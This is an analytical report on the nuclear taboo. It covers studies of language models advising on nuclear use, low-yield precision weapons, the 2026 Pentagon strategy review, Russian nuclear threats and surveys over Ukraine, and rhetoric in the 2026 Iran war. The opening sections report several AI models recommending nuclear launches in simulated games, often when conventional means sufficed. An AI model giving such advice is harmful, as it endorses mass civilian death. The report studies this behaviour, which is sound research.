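Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used a much simpler game. A model advised a country called Alpha, which had nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which had none. A nuclear launch would eliminate Beta and win the game at once, with no possible retaliation. The instructions, which did not mention civilians or ethics, said that Alpha's leaders expected to win.

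With no retaliation and no later rounds, neither deterrence nor precedent gave the model a reason to hold back. Touchent also varied what Alpha could gain. In one version Alpha was losing and could win only by launching, in another the two sides were even, and in a third Alpha was already far ahead. Touchent tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each combination. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model launched, first in English and then in Japanese.

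| Model | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 / 90 | 93 / 17 | 40 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 / 0 | 33 / 0 | 7 / 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 53 / 13 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93 / 97 | 88 / 97 | 79 / 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 97 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
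| Qwen3-Max | 100 / 93 | 100 / 87 | 100 / 97 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 / 93 | 83 / 93 | 100 / 87 |

The last column is the most revealing, because when Alpha was ahead it could guarantee victory by choosing full-scale conventional war. Beta could not exceed that level and so could not gain ground. Five language models still launched in at least 79 per cent of the English runs. In the terms of the model above, their moral cost was close to zero in this game.

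The Claude models launched far less often when prompted in Japanese, as did Gemini Pro when Alpha was winning. To test whether the language of the prompt or of the reasoning mattered more, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to think in. With an English prompt and Alpha winning, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English, 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese, and 40 per cent when given no such instruction. The instruction to reason in English contained no strategic information, yet it produced a larger change than any argument did in most of the survey experiments.

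Claude Sonnet used more moral language in Japanese and French than in English. In the English runs where Alpha was winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs whose reasoning contained moral words and in 11 of the 17 runs whose reasoning did not. The words may not have caused the restraint, since the model produces the reasoning and the decision together. But the pattern resembles Carpenter and Montgomery's finding that respondents became less willing to bomb a city after answering a question about ethics.

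Touchent suggests that the Japanese language carries the memory of the atomic bombings, for example in a prefix meaning "exposed to the bomb" that attaches to words for survivors, buildings and pianos. The evidence for this is thin. The Japanese name for Hiroshima appeared in only one of 8,646 answers. French, which has no such history, also cut Claude Sonnet's launch rate to zero when Alpha was winning, while French and Portuguese both raised Gemini Pro's from 53 to 100 per cent. Claude Opus translated the prompts, so small differences in wording could account for some of the effect.

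### A benchmark with real countries

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models for advice without giving them a game to win. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Newer models have since overtaken these as well. The benchmark has 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied which real country was making the decision and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

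In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. Claude never recommended a nuclear attack, and each of the other models did so in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent. Gemini recommended a nuclear attack most often, at 1.9 per cent, but it also recommended no escalation most often, at 58 per cent.

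The low rate of use is consistent with the taboo, as Jensen and colleagues say, but it is equally consistent with deterrence or low military utility, for the same reason that the historical record is. Some of the models' explanations referred to national policy. For example, in a smaller check of the format, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

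On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Telling the models that national survival was at stake and that some people favoured a strategic strike raised the rate significantly for only three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

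The answers also varied between runs. They were the same in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of what a model would usually recommend.

### What the comparison supports

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to the escalation questions, reached the tactical level in 64 per cent of Payne's games and launched in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's English and Japanese runs. The percentages measure different things, since a long game offers many chances to escalate, but that alone cannot explain such a wide gap. The set-up evidently matters a great deal. Payne and Touchent gave the models a contest to win, and Touchent removed every reason not to launch except a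 moral one.

These studies do not show that models are more willing to use nuclear weapons than officials are. Neither Touchent nor Jensen and colleagues gave their scenarios to people, and Payne compared the models with human behavior in history. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a 2024 wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. They found that models could be more aggressive, but the game had no nuclear options. DETEX allows a looser comparison. Its designers also made nuclear use attractive, but the officials still found no use for nuclear weapons.

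Panda and Reddie argue that games between models are evidence of how models behave, not how people would. They also think the escalation is unsurprising. Much of the writing on nuclear strategy concerns threats and resolve, and much less covers accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war after limited use. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while records of the private meetings where officials express doubts rarely become training data. A model may therefore have learnt more from speeches like Dulles's than from the hesitation recorded in the minutes of those meetings.

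Models have also been trained on text about the taboo but have never been subject to its sanctions. Pauly's players faced no such sanctions during a game either, but they had spent their careers among people who did. Payne adds that models do not feel the fear that Kennedy and Khrushchev felt in 1962. Yet Claude's answers in Japanese suggest that restraint does not always require fear, since moral language accompanied restraint in a system that had nothing to be afraid of.

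Another explanation Payne offers is that the human taboo may also be weak but has never faced enough pressure to reveal this. Payne calls this survivorship bias, because all the crises we can study since 1945 ended without nuclear use.

The term fits limited nuclear use less well than all-out nuclear war, which might have left few historians to record it, because a bomb dropped in Korea would be in the record just as Hiroshima is. The problem with limited use is that there are so few cases. If each of the ten wars on Paul's list had independently carried a one-in-five chance of nuclear use, the probability of no use in any of them would be 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11 per cent. With a one-in-ten chance in each war, it would be 35 per cent. Ten wars without nuclear use are therefore compatible with a restraint that fails fairly often, whether it comes from a taboo, a tradition or deterrence.

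## Low-yield precision weapons

Ten wars may be too few to distinguish between the explanations of non-use, but a change in the weapons may help. The United States, Russia and China are investing in nuclear weapons that are less powerful and much more accurate than most Cold War weapons. In some attacks they would kill far fewer people, and the explanations differ on whether that makes nuclear use more likely.

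### Smaller explosions and better aim

The Minuteman III, the main American land-based missile, carries a 300-kiloton warhead, equal to 300,000 tons of TNT. About half of these warheads would land within 120 to 200 metres of the target. The B61-12, a guided bomb dropped from aircraft, can be set to 0.3, 1.5, 10 or 50 kilotons, and half of these bombs may land within five metres of the target.

A more accurate weapon can destroy a small, hard target such as a missile silo with less explosive power. The distance at which blast destroys the silo grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so a weapon with a thousandth of the yield has a tenth of the reach. If a 300-kiloton warhead can destroy a silo from up to 200 metres away, a bomb at its lowest setting of 0.3 kilotons must explode within about 20 metres. If half the weapons of a given type land within c metres of the target, the chance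 that one lands within r metres is roughly 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²). The chance of landing close enough to destroy the silo is therefore 66 per cent for the warhead if its c is 160 metres, and almost 100 per cent for the bomb if its c is five metres.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that an American attack on China's silos with Minuteman warheads would kill three to four million people. Precision weapons might reduce the death toll to as few as 700. Much of the difference comes from fallout, since a weak explosion above the ground produces far less.

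That estimate applies only to silos, which are well away from large cities. Any nuclear weapon used over a city would be indiscriminate, however small or well aimed, and even in a remote area, fire and radiation could spread unpredictably. At its highest setting, the B61-12 is about three times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

Better aim would have helped much less in the wars described above, because it does not reveal soldiers under forest cover or make an armoured division less dispersed. Conventional bombs have become more accurate too, so Mueller could accept all these figures and still doubt that nuclear weapons add much.

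### Cost and credibility

Deterrence depends on how much damage retaliation would do and how likely the opponent thinks it is. These two factors, damage and credibility, lead to opposite predictions about precision weapons. Larkin and Goddard (2025), in *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, an interview about their article *Nuclear Shibboleths*, describe a dispute between people who emphasize damage and people who emphasize credibility.

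If leaders hold back because the consequences would be catastrophic, smaller weapons weaken that restraint. A leader may expect a limited strike to bring a limited reply, or none. William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense, told the Senate in 2017 that he had never been able to imagine recommending a nuclear first strike, because it would probably end civilisation. That reason does not obviously apply to a 0.3-kiloton bomb dropped on a remote bunker. In an interview the same year, James Cartwright, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, said of giving the weapons real precision, "Does it make them more usable? It could be."

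If leaders hold back because they believe the threat of retaliation, precision weapons should strengthen restraint. Eisenhower's government threatened massive retaliation against aggression, and critics objected that this left the United States to choose between surrender and suicide. An enemy might doubt that a president would choose suicide. A small, accurate weapon gives the president a response he might order. In 2018 Jim Mattis, then Secretary of Defense, defended new low-yield weapons by arguing that the country had to be able to respond in kind.

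Both predictions can be true because they concern different decisions. In the table, which uses invented numbers, an all-out reply does 1,000 units of harm to its victim and a small one does 30.

| Decision | Expected reply | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent makes a small strike on a state that has only large weapons | All-out, with a 1% chance | 10 |
| An opponent makes a small strike on a state that also has small weapons | Small, with a 50% chance | 15 |
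| The state itself strikes first with a large weapon | All-out, with a 50% chance | 500 |
| The state itself strikes first with a small weapon | Small, with a 50% chance | 15 |

An opponent who would gain 12 from a small strike is deterred if the state has both small and large weapons, but not if it has only large ones. But having small weapons also reduces the state's expected loss from striking first from 500 to 15. Most of the restraint that used to come from fear of retaliation must then come from moral concerns and caution about setting a precedent.

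Any small strike might also grow into an all-out war. A 1 per cent chance of this adds 10 to the expected loss from each small strike, whoever launches it. Fear of losing control therefore restrains both sides, and a government that becomes confident it can manage escalation has less reason to hold back.

Very accurate weapons can also make a crisis less stable. A state that could destroy an opponent's missiles in their silos might be tempted to strike first, and the opponent might launch early to avoid losing them. Sagan and the lawyer Allen Weiner, among others, want American nuclear plans to follow the laws of war, but they also want the United States to promise not to strike first.

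American forces kept thousands of tactical nuclear weapons for decades during the Cold War and used none, which is some evidence against the more pessimistic prediction. But most of those weapons were inaccurate, so larger weapons could do nearly all the same jobs better, and a precise weapon of the same yield would have caused less incidental damage.

### When the taboo and noncombatant immunity disagree

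During the Cold War, people who objected to nuclear weapons and people who objected to killing civilians would usually have opposed the same strikes. They could disagree about a precise nuclear attack on an isolated military target, which might kill few civilians.

The taboo should make a low-yield precision strike no more acceptable than a larger nuclear attack, because it forbids nuclear weapons of any size. President Kennedy said in December 1962 that anyone who resorts to nuclear weapons "moves into a whole new world". He reasoned that nobody could prevent escalation afterwards, so his remark supports a clear line between nuclear and conventional weapons but doesn't show that he thought a small strike immoral. A survey by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco, which comes closer to testing the taboo, found that Russians would not support even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area.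 Concern for people in the blast area cannot explain that answer, but fear of what would follow could.

The stigma against a weapon need not depend on how many people it kills. After the First World War, supporters of chemical weapons argued that gas was more humane than high explosives because it killed fewer people, much as others now defend precise nuclear weapons. Gas remained stigmatized, partly because people associated it with poison. If nuclear weapons carry a similar stigma, reducing the death toll from millions to hundreds may not remove it.

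The comparison with gas is limited because wind and protective masks made gas unreliable, so armies gave up less by renouncing it than they would by renouncing an effective weapon. Iraq's use of gas against Iran in the 1980s also shows that a stigma can survive being violated. The history of gas is therefore better evidence that people will continue to condemn low-yield nuclear weapons than that governments will never use them.

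The principle of noncombatant immunity could make the use of low-yield precision weapons more likely. It forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and incidental deaths out of proportion to the military aim, so a strike expected to kill few civilians may satisfy it. In 2013 Barack Obama's government directed the armed forces to apply these rules to nuclear plans and to minimise harm to civilians. Supporters of precision weapons on these grounds accept that nuclear use may become more thinkable, but think better protection for civilians and more believable threats are worth the risk. The finding that survey respondents became more willing to approve a nuclear strike as civilian deaths fell is consistent with the prediction of more use.

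### How a norm could justify a nuclear strike

So far this report has treated each norm as a fixed rule that is either strong or weak. Larkin and Goddard prefer to study norm contestation, in which people argue about what a norm means and which of several conflicting norms applies. A government could argue that a small nuclear strike would kill fewer people than continuing a conventional war. Suppose officials expect 700 deaths from the nuclear strike and 5,000 from a month of bombing. Someone who cares only about saving civilians would then have a moral reason to choose the nuclear weapon, and the moral cost m in the model above would become negative.

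Drones provide a precedent for how precise weapons can help narrow a norm. Many states had accepted a norm against assassination before armed drones with precise missiles made it easier to kill a chosen person from a distance at little risk to the attacker. Supporters called the practice "targeted killing" rather than assassination, described it as self-defence that would prevent terrorist attacks, and pointed out that a precise missile spared bystanders. They used noncombatant immunity and the right of self-defence to narrow the norm against assassination.

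The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made a nuclear version of this argument in the 1980s. After American Catholic bishops condemned deterrence because it relied on instruments of mass slaughter, he replied that there were moral as well as military grounds for developing precise nuclear weapons that would kill fewer people unintentionally. Today's campaigners may be open to the same reply. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which promoted the 2017 treaty banning them, calls them the most "inhumane and indiscriminate weapons ever created". A manufacturer can claim to have met part of this objection with a better guidance system. The public might then come to see the distinction between precise and imprecise weapons as more important than the one between nuclear and conventional weapons, which Dulles had tried and failed to erase.

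However, drone strikes became familiar through repetition, and many were small enough to attract little attention. No government could introduce nuclear strikes so gradually, because the first would be world news within hours and opponents could retaliate with their own nuclear weapons. The comparison with drones therefore shows how officials might justify a nuclear strike, but it is weaker evidence that the justification would succeed.

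Norm contestation also makes a weaker prediction than the other four mechanisms, because it allows either side to win. When asked how the new weapons affect the future of non-use, Goddard replied that "nobody knows". The approach does suggest watching whether governments begin to describe small nuclear weapons as the humane choice.

### The Pentagon's 2026 nuclear strategy review

In March 2026 Robert Kadlec, a Pentagon official, told Congress about a "nuclear strategy review" that would consider more nuclear weapons for regional wars (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, leads the review and said on 5 August that it would examine "rationally employable, limited options" (Liang, 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*). The United States already has the B61-12 bomb and a low-yield warhead for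 submarine missiles, and the navy plans to add a nuclear cruise missile by 2032. The Pentagon will not publish the review (Breaking Defense, 2026, *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say*).

Colby's argument is mainly about credibility. According to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*, he worries less about a surprise attack on the United States than about a regional war that spreads after someone uses a nuclear weapon locally. He thinks a president offered only enormous strikes in such a war would probably refuse to order one. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*, also supported low-yield options, saying they would "raise the nuclear threshold" by convincing adversaries that limited use would gain them nothing. Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for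 the Trump Administration* (2026) likewise recommends a "full toolbox" of conventional and nuclear options.

Critics expect the plans to lower the threshold for nuclear use. On 24 November, Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley asked the Pentagon to drop them, warning that leaders may think such weapons more "usable" (Common Dreams, *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, 2026). In *Donald Trump Will Soon Have New Ways to Start a Nuclear War*, the nuclear policy analyst Cirincione (2026) expects the plans to make nuclear war much more likely. The two sides are partly talking about different thresholds. Supporters mean the point at which Russia or China would use a small weapon, while critics worry at least as much about the point at which an American president would.

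Firstpost's *‘Blurring line between conventional, nuclear forces’* (2026) quotes Cirincione as saying that AI models in wargames escalate to global war 95 per cent of the time. This claim needs correcting, because the figure matches the share of games in Payne's tournament that reached tactical nuclear use, and few of those games ended in all-out war.

The critics would welcome at least one change that Colby reportedly wants, which is to give less weight to "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can launch. Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that this requirement drives up the size of arsenals and gives Russia and China a reason to fire early in a crisis. Lieber and Press's figure of 700 deaths, the most striking number in favour of precision weapons, is for an attack of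 this kind, and the review may give that mission less weight.

Some supporters of a larger arsenal object that small nuclear threats are believable only if the United States could also win at every higher level of escalation. Colby replies that China has nuclear weapons too, so neither country can "absolutely dominate".

Breaking Defense reports that Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, wants a variety of launchers partly to create "ambiguity" about which weapons are in a region. That ambiguity could lead to the mistake Colby himself fears, in which one side takes a limited move for preparations for a total attack, because an enemy who cannot tell what a launcher carries may assume the worst.

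Officials have made little use of the humanitarian argument that contestation scholars expected. In his long speech to the National War College, *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, Colby repeatedly calls for proportion between the burdens Americans would bear and the interests they have at stake. He hardly applies the idea to foreign civilians. This reasoning follows the logic of consequences, as does most of the published criticism, which warns of escalation. Correll's language may do more to blur the line that the taboo protects, because he described a single range of options from non-explosive measures through conventional force to "some kind of limited nuclear exchange".

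A credible promise never to use nuclear weapons first would separate the two effects in the table. The United States could still answer a small nuclear strike in kind, but it would give up the option of using a low-yield weapon first. The Pentagon has not made that promise. Its declared policy still allows first use in extreme circumstances, and officials gave little indication of whether the new weapons would be used to start a nuclear exchange or only to respond to one.

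Colby's earlier writing suggests why he might want to keep the option of using nuclear weapons first. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), he predicted in 2014 that Washington might rely on nuclear weapons to compensate for conventional inferiority in a war over Taiwan. In 2022 he recommended limited nuclear strikes on targets that China's government values, for "selective and conditional cost-imposition". In his War College speech he again called for selective cost-imposition, but did not say whether the means would be nuclear. If American conventional forces were losing, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first would remove the option he had described. The Arms Control Association calls keeping that option "cheaper deterrence at greater risk of uncontrolled escalation".

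## Russia's war in Ukraine and the 2026 war on Iran

Since 2022 Russia has fought a large war in Ukraine, and the United States and Israel have fought one in Iran, both against opponents without nuclear weapons. None of the three had used a nuclear weapon by early December 2026. People discussed nuclear use far more openly than they had during the Korean or Vietnam wars, but private records like those that revealed Dulles's and McNamara's reasoning will probably stay closed for decades. It is therefore easier to see how governments and publics reacted to nuclear threats than to learn why leaders held back.

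### Threats over Ukraine and the replies to them

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, President Vladimir Putin threatened anyone who interfered with consequences unlike any in their history. Three days later he ordered Russia's strategic nuclear forces to a higher state of readiness. In *The limits of nuclear threats*, Podvig (2026) interprets this as a claim that nuclear powers have special rights. Most other governments rejected the claim, and the UN General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to "deplore" the order.

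Russian officials then denied any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and pointed to their published doctrine, which since 2014 had allowed nuclear use only in response to a nuclear attack or to conventional aggression that put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy. The second condition was hard to apply to Ukraine, because Russia had started the war and could avoid defeat by withdrawing. But American officials had long suspected that the real threshold was lower, and that Russia might use a nuclear weapon to force an end to a conventional war.

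The condition mattered most in autumn 2022, when the Russian army was retreating. Moscow announced that it had annexed the Ukrainian regions it held and would protect them "with all available forces and means". If those regions were Russian, Moscow could call their loss a threat to the state. According to press reports cited by Smetana and Onderco (2024) in *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the American government believed at about this time that Russia was on the brink of using a tactical nuclear weapon.

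The leaders of China, India and Germany publicly opposed any nuclear use. CSIS's *Why Russia Is Changing Its Nuclear Doctrine Now* repeats a common belief that Chinese and Indian leaders also pressed Putin directly in October 2022, but adds that many states were reluctant to condemn Russia in public. In November the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Under this pressure, Russia officially stated that its doctrine "does not admit of expansive interpretation".

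Two years later, in November 2024, Russia expanded the doctrine itself to allow nuclear use against conventional aggression that creates "a critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. This is a lower bar than a threat to the state's existence. Podvig doubts that the change made it easier to justify a nuclear strike to keep regions that most of the world regards as Ukrainian. But Ukrainian troops had invaded Russia's own Kursk region that August and still held part of it when the new text appeared, and Russia drove them out with conventional forces.

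The threats continued in August 2026, when sources close to the Kremlin told Bloomberg that a growing number of Russian officials thought Putin might eventually use tactical nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Meduza's *Kremlin sources tell Bloomberg that Putin is preparing to escalate the war* (2026) adds that Bloomberg found no sign of preparations for nuclear use, and that Alexander Gabuev, who directs the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center, called the risk extremely low.

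In late September Russia warned NATO in a diplomatic note that it was ready to use nuclear weapons if the alliance tried to cut off Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. On 1 October Putin said that a direct attack there would "inevitably and immediately" raise the question of using every weapon Russia had. He described NATO as an enemy "twice our size" and Russia's weapons as its "competitive advantage", according to *World living through a dangerous moment, says Putin* (The Straits Times, 2026). NATO reasoned in much the same way in 1954, when it planned to use nuclear weapons first against a larger Soviet army.

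Kaliningrad is internationally recognised as Russian, and NATO has three nuclear-armed members, so this threat resembles ordinary deterrence. The threats of 2022 challenged the norm more because Russia was using its arsenal to protect an invasion. VCDNP's *International Norms, Nuclear Taboo, and the Risk of Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2023) reports that Tannenwald drew a similar distinction at a webinar in March 2023, between an explicit threat in particular circumstances and the "background threats" that all deterrence involves.

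### What is known about Moscow's reasons

Outsiders know what Russia announced and that it did not use a nuclear weapon, but they do not know whether Putin seriously considered using one in autumn 2022. American officials' alarm shows what they believed, but even if they were right, it does not show what changed his mind. Any account of his motives is therefore an inference.

Deterrence plausibly helps explain why Russia has not used nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and no ally bound by treaty to defend it, so a nuclear reply to a single strike was unlikely. But Putin could not be sure that NATO would stay out of the war afterwards, and a war with NATO could have become nuclear. Azodi says in *Why Didn’t US Nukes Force Iran to Capitulate* that fear of escalation also contributed to Western hesitation over sending Ukraine long-range missiles, although NATO states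 went on supplying advanced weapons.

The weapons' limited military utility probably mattered as well. The Ukrainian army was spread along a long front, and dispersed troops make poor nuclear targets, as Powell's staff had found in 1990. Strikes near the front could also have contaminated land that Russia had just claimed. Russia might instead have used a single explosion to try to frighten Ukraine or its supporters into a settlement. Nobody can calculate whether that would have worked, so low utility is a weaker explanation for why Russia did not try it.

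Some evidence for the norm comes from Sergey Karaganov, a Russian foreign policy expert who had called for nuclear strikes on a NATO country to restore the fear that nuclear weapons once inspired. In 2024 he admitted that Russia would first have to explain itself to the "World Majority countries", meaning states outside the West. Like the American generals who wanted to use the bomb in Korea, he had no reason to invent an obstacle to his own proposal.

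Russian officials argued about whether an exceptional condition for using nuclear weapons had been met, and they changed what would meet it, first by annexing territory and later by rewriting the condition. They did not argue, as Dulles had, that a nuclear weapon was just another weapon. Larkin and Goddard describe this kind of norm contestation, and it suggests that Moscow thought it needed a justification that other governments might accept.

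None of this shows that Putin thinks nuclear use is wrong. China and India were among the few large countries still willing to do business with him, so he had a selfish reason to listen to them. Chinese and Indian leaders may have thought a strike immoral, or may have worried about the precedent it would set in Asia, where both countries have nuclear-armed neighbours. As with the allied opinion that troubled Eisenhower, only part of this pressure is evidence of a moral norm.

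Podvig goes too far in concluding from the episode that nuclear weapons are "essentially unusable", because Russia never faced the situation in which it would be most tempted to use them. Azodi reports that American intelligence agencies judged that Moscow would be most likely to use nuclear weapons only if the state or the regime faced an existential threat. In the model above, the gain from a strike may never have been large enough for a moral cost to matter.

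### Surveys of Russians

Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, has argued that fear of losing broad support at home would keep Putin from breaking the taboo. Surveys can measure whether Russians would object to the use of nuclear weapons, but not whether Putin would care about their objections.

In 2021, before the full invasion of Ukraine, Smetana and Onderco gave 1,507 Russians different versions of a story in which Russia was fighting NATO in the Baltics and considered a limited nuclear strike to avoid defeat (*From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?*, 2023). Respondents were significantly more averse to nuclear strikes than to the same use of conventional missiles. They disapproved of a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area about as much as they disapproved of a nuclear strike in a more escalated version of the story.

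However, people gave similar answers when asked what worried them about the nuclear and conventional strikes. Their main concerns were civilian casualties and the victims' suffering. Perhaps they expected a nuclear weapon to cause more of the same harm, but that cannot explain why they disliked an explosion where nobody lived.

In June 2024 Smetana and Onderco surveyed another 1,600 Russians through the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster. They found that 29 per cent agreed with a nuclear strike on a NATO base in Poland to avert defeat in the Baltics, compared with 28 per cent in 2021. Support was about the same for a strike on a military target in Ukraine, even though the alternative was to lose Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014 with most of the public's approval.

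Support for a demonstration explosion over the Black Sea was higher, at 36 per cent. If the three scenarios were shown to groups of equal size, chance would seldom produce a 7-point gap. By 2024, some Russians who opposed a strike on a military target seem to have been willing to accept a demonstration, though almost two thirds of respondents still rejected one.

Smetana and Onderco argue that fear of NATO's retaliation cannot be the whole explanation, because Ukraine has no nuclear guarantee from NATO, yet Russians were no more willing to strike it. The loss of Crimea should also have made that strike more tempting. This is good evidence of an aversion to the weapon itself, but it is not conclusive, because respondents may have expected NATO to respond anyway or worried about fallout so close to Russia.

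Their 2024 article takes the lack of change since 2021 as a sign that Russians' belief in the taboo is "rather firm". But according to Peace Research Center Prague's later analysis, *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, Russians had become more used to the idea of nuclear use but also more afraid of NATO's retaliation, and the two changes may have cancelled out. If so, moral aversion weakened while deterrence grew, and support for nuclear use could rise once the fear fades.

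The Levada Center has also asked Russians directly whether using nuclear weapons in the conflict in Ukraine could be justified.

| Date | Could be justified | Could not be justified |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 29% | 56% |
| June 2024 | 34% | 52% |
| November 2024 | 39% | |
| June 2025 | 24% | 65% |
| June 2026 | 29% | 60% |

Levada Center's *Conflict with Ukraine* (2025) gives the June 2025 result and the 15-point fall since November 2024. The figures for 2023 and June 2024 come from The Kyiv Independent (2024), and those for 2026 from Russia Matters' *More Russians Oppose Use of Nukes Against Ukraine* (2026). Levada interviewed 1,604 people in their homes in June 2025 and puts the sampling error at no more than 2.9 points for a result near 25 per cent. The fall is therefore too large to be explained by chance, but the 5-point rise since then is only slightly larger than chance might produce.

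Denis Volkov, Levada's director, blamed the earlier rise on constant talk about nuclear weapons by officials and the media. "Discussing this topic in the public space gives an impression that it's possible", he told The Moscow Times (2024). Such talk might erode a taboo, but public acceptance later fell well below its 2023 level. By June 2025 two thirds of Russians wanted peace talks, and some may have seen less need for extreme measures.

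The question also does not specify who uses nuclear weapons first. In November 2022 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Levada ran a survey that included the answer "only if the other side uses them first". Twenty-three per cent chose it, 69 per cent said that Russian use would never be justified, and 3 per cent called it justified without that condition. Support for first use is unlikely to have jumped from 3 to 29 per cent in the next five months, so many people in Levada's later polls were probably thinking of retaliation, which the taboo does not forbid.

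Putin could ignore all of these answers. Russia.Post's *The Use of Nuclear Weapons No Longer Seems Unthinkable in Russia* (2024) warns that the authorities do not base their decisions on public opinion. Smetana and Onderco reply that the Kremlin polls constantly, and that Putin probably delayed mobilisation in 2022 because he feared a backlash. But mobilisation took men from their families, whereas most Russians would lose nothing at first from a nuclear strike on Ukraine.

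### Repeating the experiments in five countries

Russia's threats might also have changed opinion elsewhere. *Investigating the strength of the “nuclear taboo” after Russia’s invasion of Ukraine* (2026), presented in June 2026, examined whether attitudes had changed since the invasion. The researchers repeated selected pre-invasion experiments with 13,200 respondents and combined the old and new results. They ran paired experiments in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India. Only the conference abstract is public, and it does not include the results.

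Repeating an old experiment is a better test of whether attitudes have changed than comparing polls with different wording, but it cannot identify what caused a change. A rise in support for nuclear use in India, for example, might have more to do with relations with Pakistan than with Russia's war in Ukraine. The Russian surveys also show that overall support can stay the same while the norm weakens and fear of retaliation grows.

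Attitudes to possessing nuclear weapons have already changed. Onderco's *Hawks in the making?* surveyed the same Europeans in September 2020 and June 2022 and found them much more favourable to nuclear deterrence the second time. Finland and Sweden joined NATO, and South Korea's president briefly called for a national bomb. Many threatened countries concluded from the war in Ukraine that they should rely more on nuclear deterrence, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Altered Nuclear Order in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War*. This is a setback for disarmament, but someone can want a nuclear-armed ally's protection and still think it wrong to use nuclear weapons first.

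### Nuclear talk during the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of its senior military leadership. Iran, which had enriched uranium but no bomb, struck back at Israel and American bases and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil.

On 13 March David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said on a podcast that the United States should find a way out of the war. He warned that Israel "could get seriously destroyed" and might then consider using a nuclear weapon, according to *Trump Says Israel ‘Would Never’ Use Nuclear Weapons*. Three days later a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether Sacks had told him this. Trump said he had not and added, "Israel would never do that" (Mediaite, *Trump Shoots Down Advisor’s Claim Israel Might Nuke Iran*).

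Neither remark reveals much about Israel's intentions. Sacks was not a defence official and gave no evidence of Israeli planning, while Trump had an obvious interest in reassuring people about an ally. Still, Sacks was describing a threat to Israel's survival, the situation in which its restraint would be most doubtful. In the survey by Dill and colleagues, Israelis had been the most willing of four publics to support nuclear use.

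On 7 April, Trump threatened that a "whole civilization will die tonight" (The Standard, 2026). He agreed to a ceasefire within hours. The threat did not mention nuclear weapons, but it raised fears that he was considering them, according to *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall* (Davenport, 2026).

On 23 April he ruled out using nuclear weapons and gave two reasons. The first was military utility, since the United States had already "decimated" Iran by conventional means. The second was that a nuclear weapon "should never be allowed to be used by anybody" (Reuters, 2026), which is a clear statement of the norm and applies to every country. But when reporters asked again on 31 August, he mentioned only the first. He said there was "no reason for it" because Iran was already defeated, and he called the question stupid (Nicastro, 2026, in *Iran War Day 186*).

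As in 1991, this is weak evidence for the norm because the Americans never seemed close to losing. Trump also never faced the choice in Sagan and Valentino's imagined war with Iran. His public statements are more telling. He threatened to destroy a civilisation but later felt able to promise that he would not use a nuclear weapon. This is consistent with Tannenwald's permissive effects, in which people tolerate talk of enormous destruction by other means while nuclear weapons remain forbidden.

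A nuclear weapon did have some advantage against one possible target, Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. Annahar's *The return of nuclear threats in the Middle East* (2026), an opinion article, describes proposals to destroy the stockpile with small nuclear weapons. As in the Syrian experiment, horror of nuclear weapons could have been an argument for using one to keep Iran from building its own.

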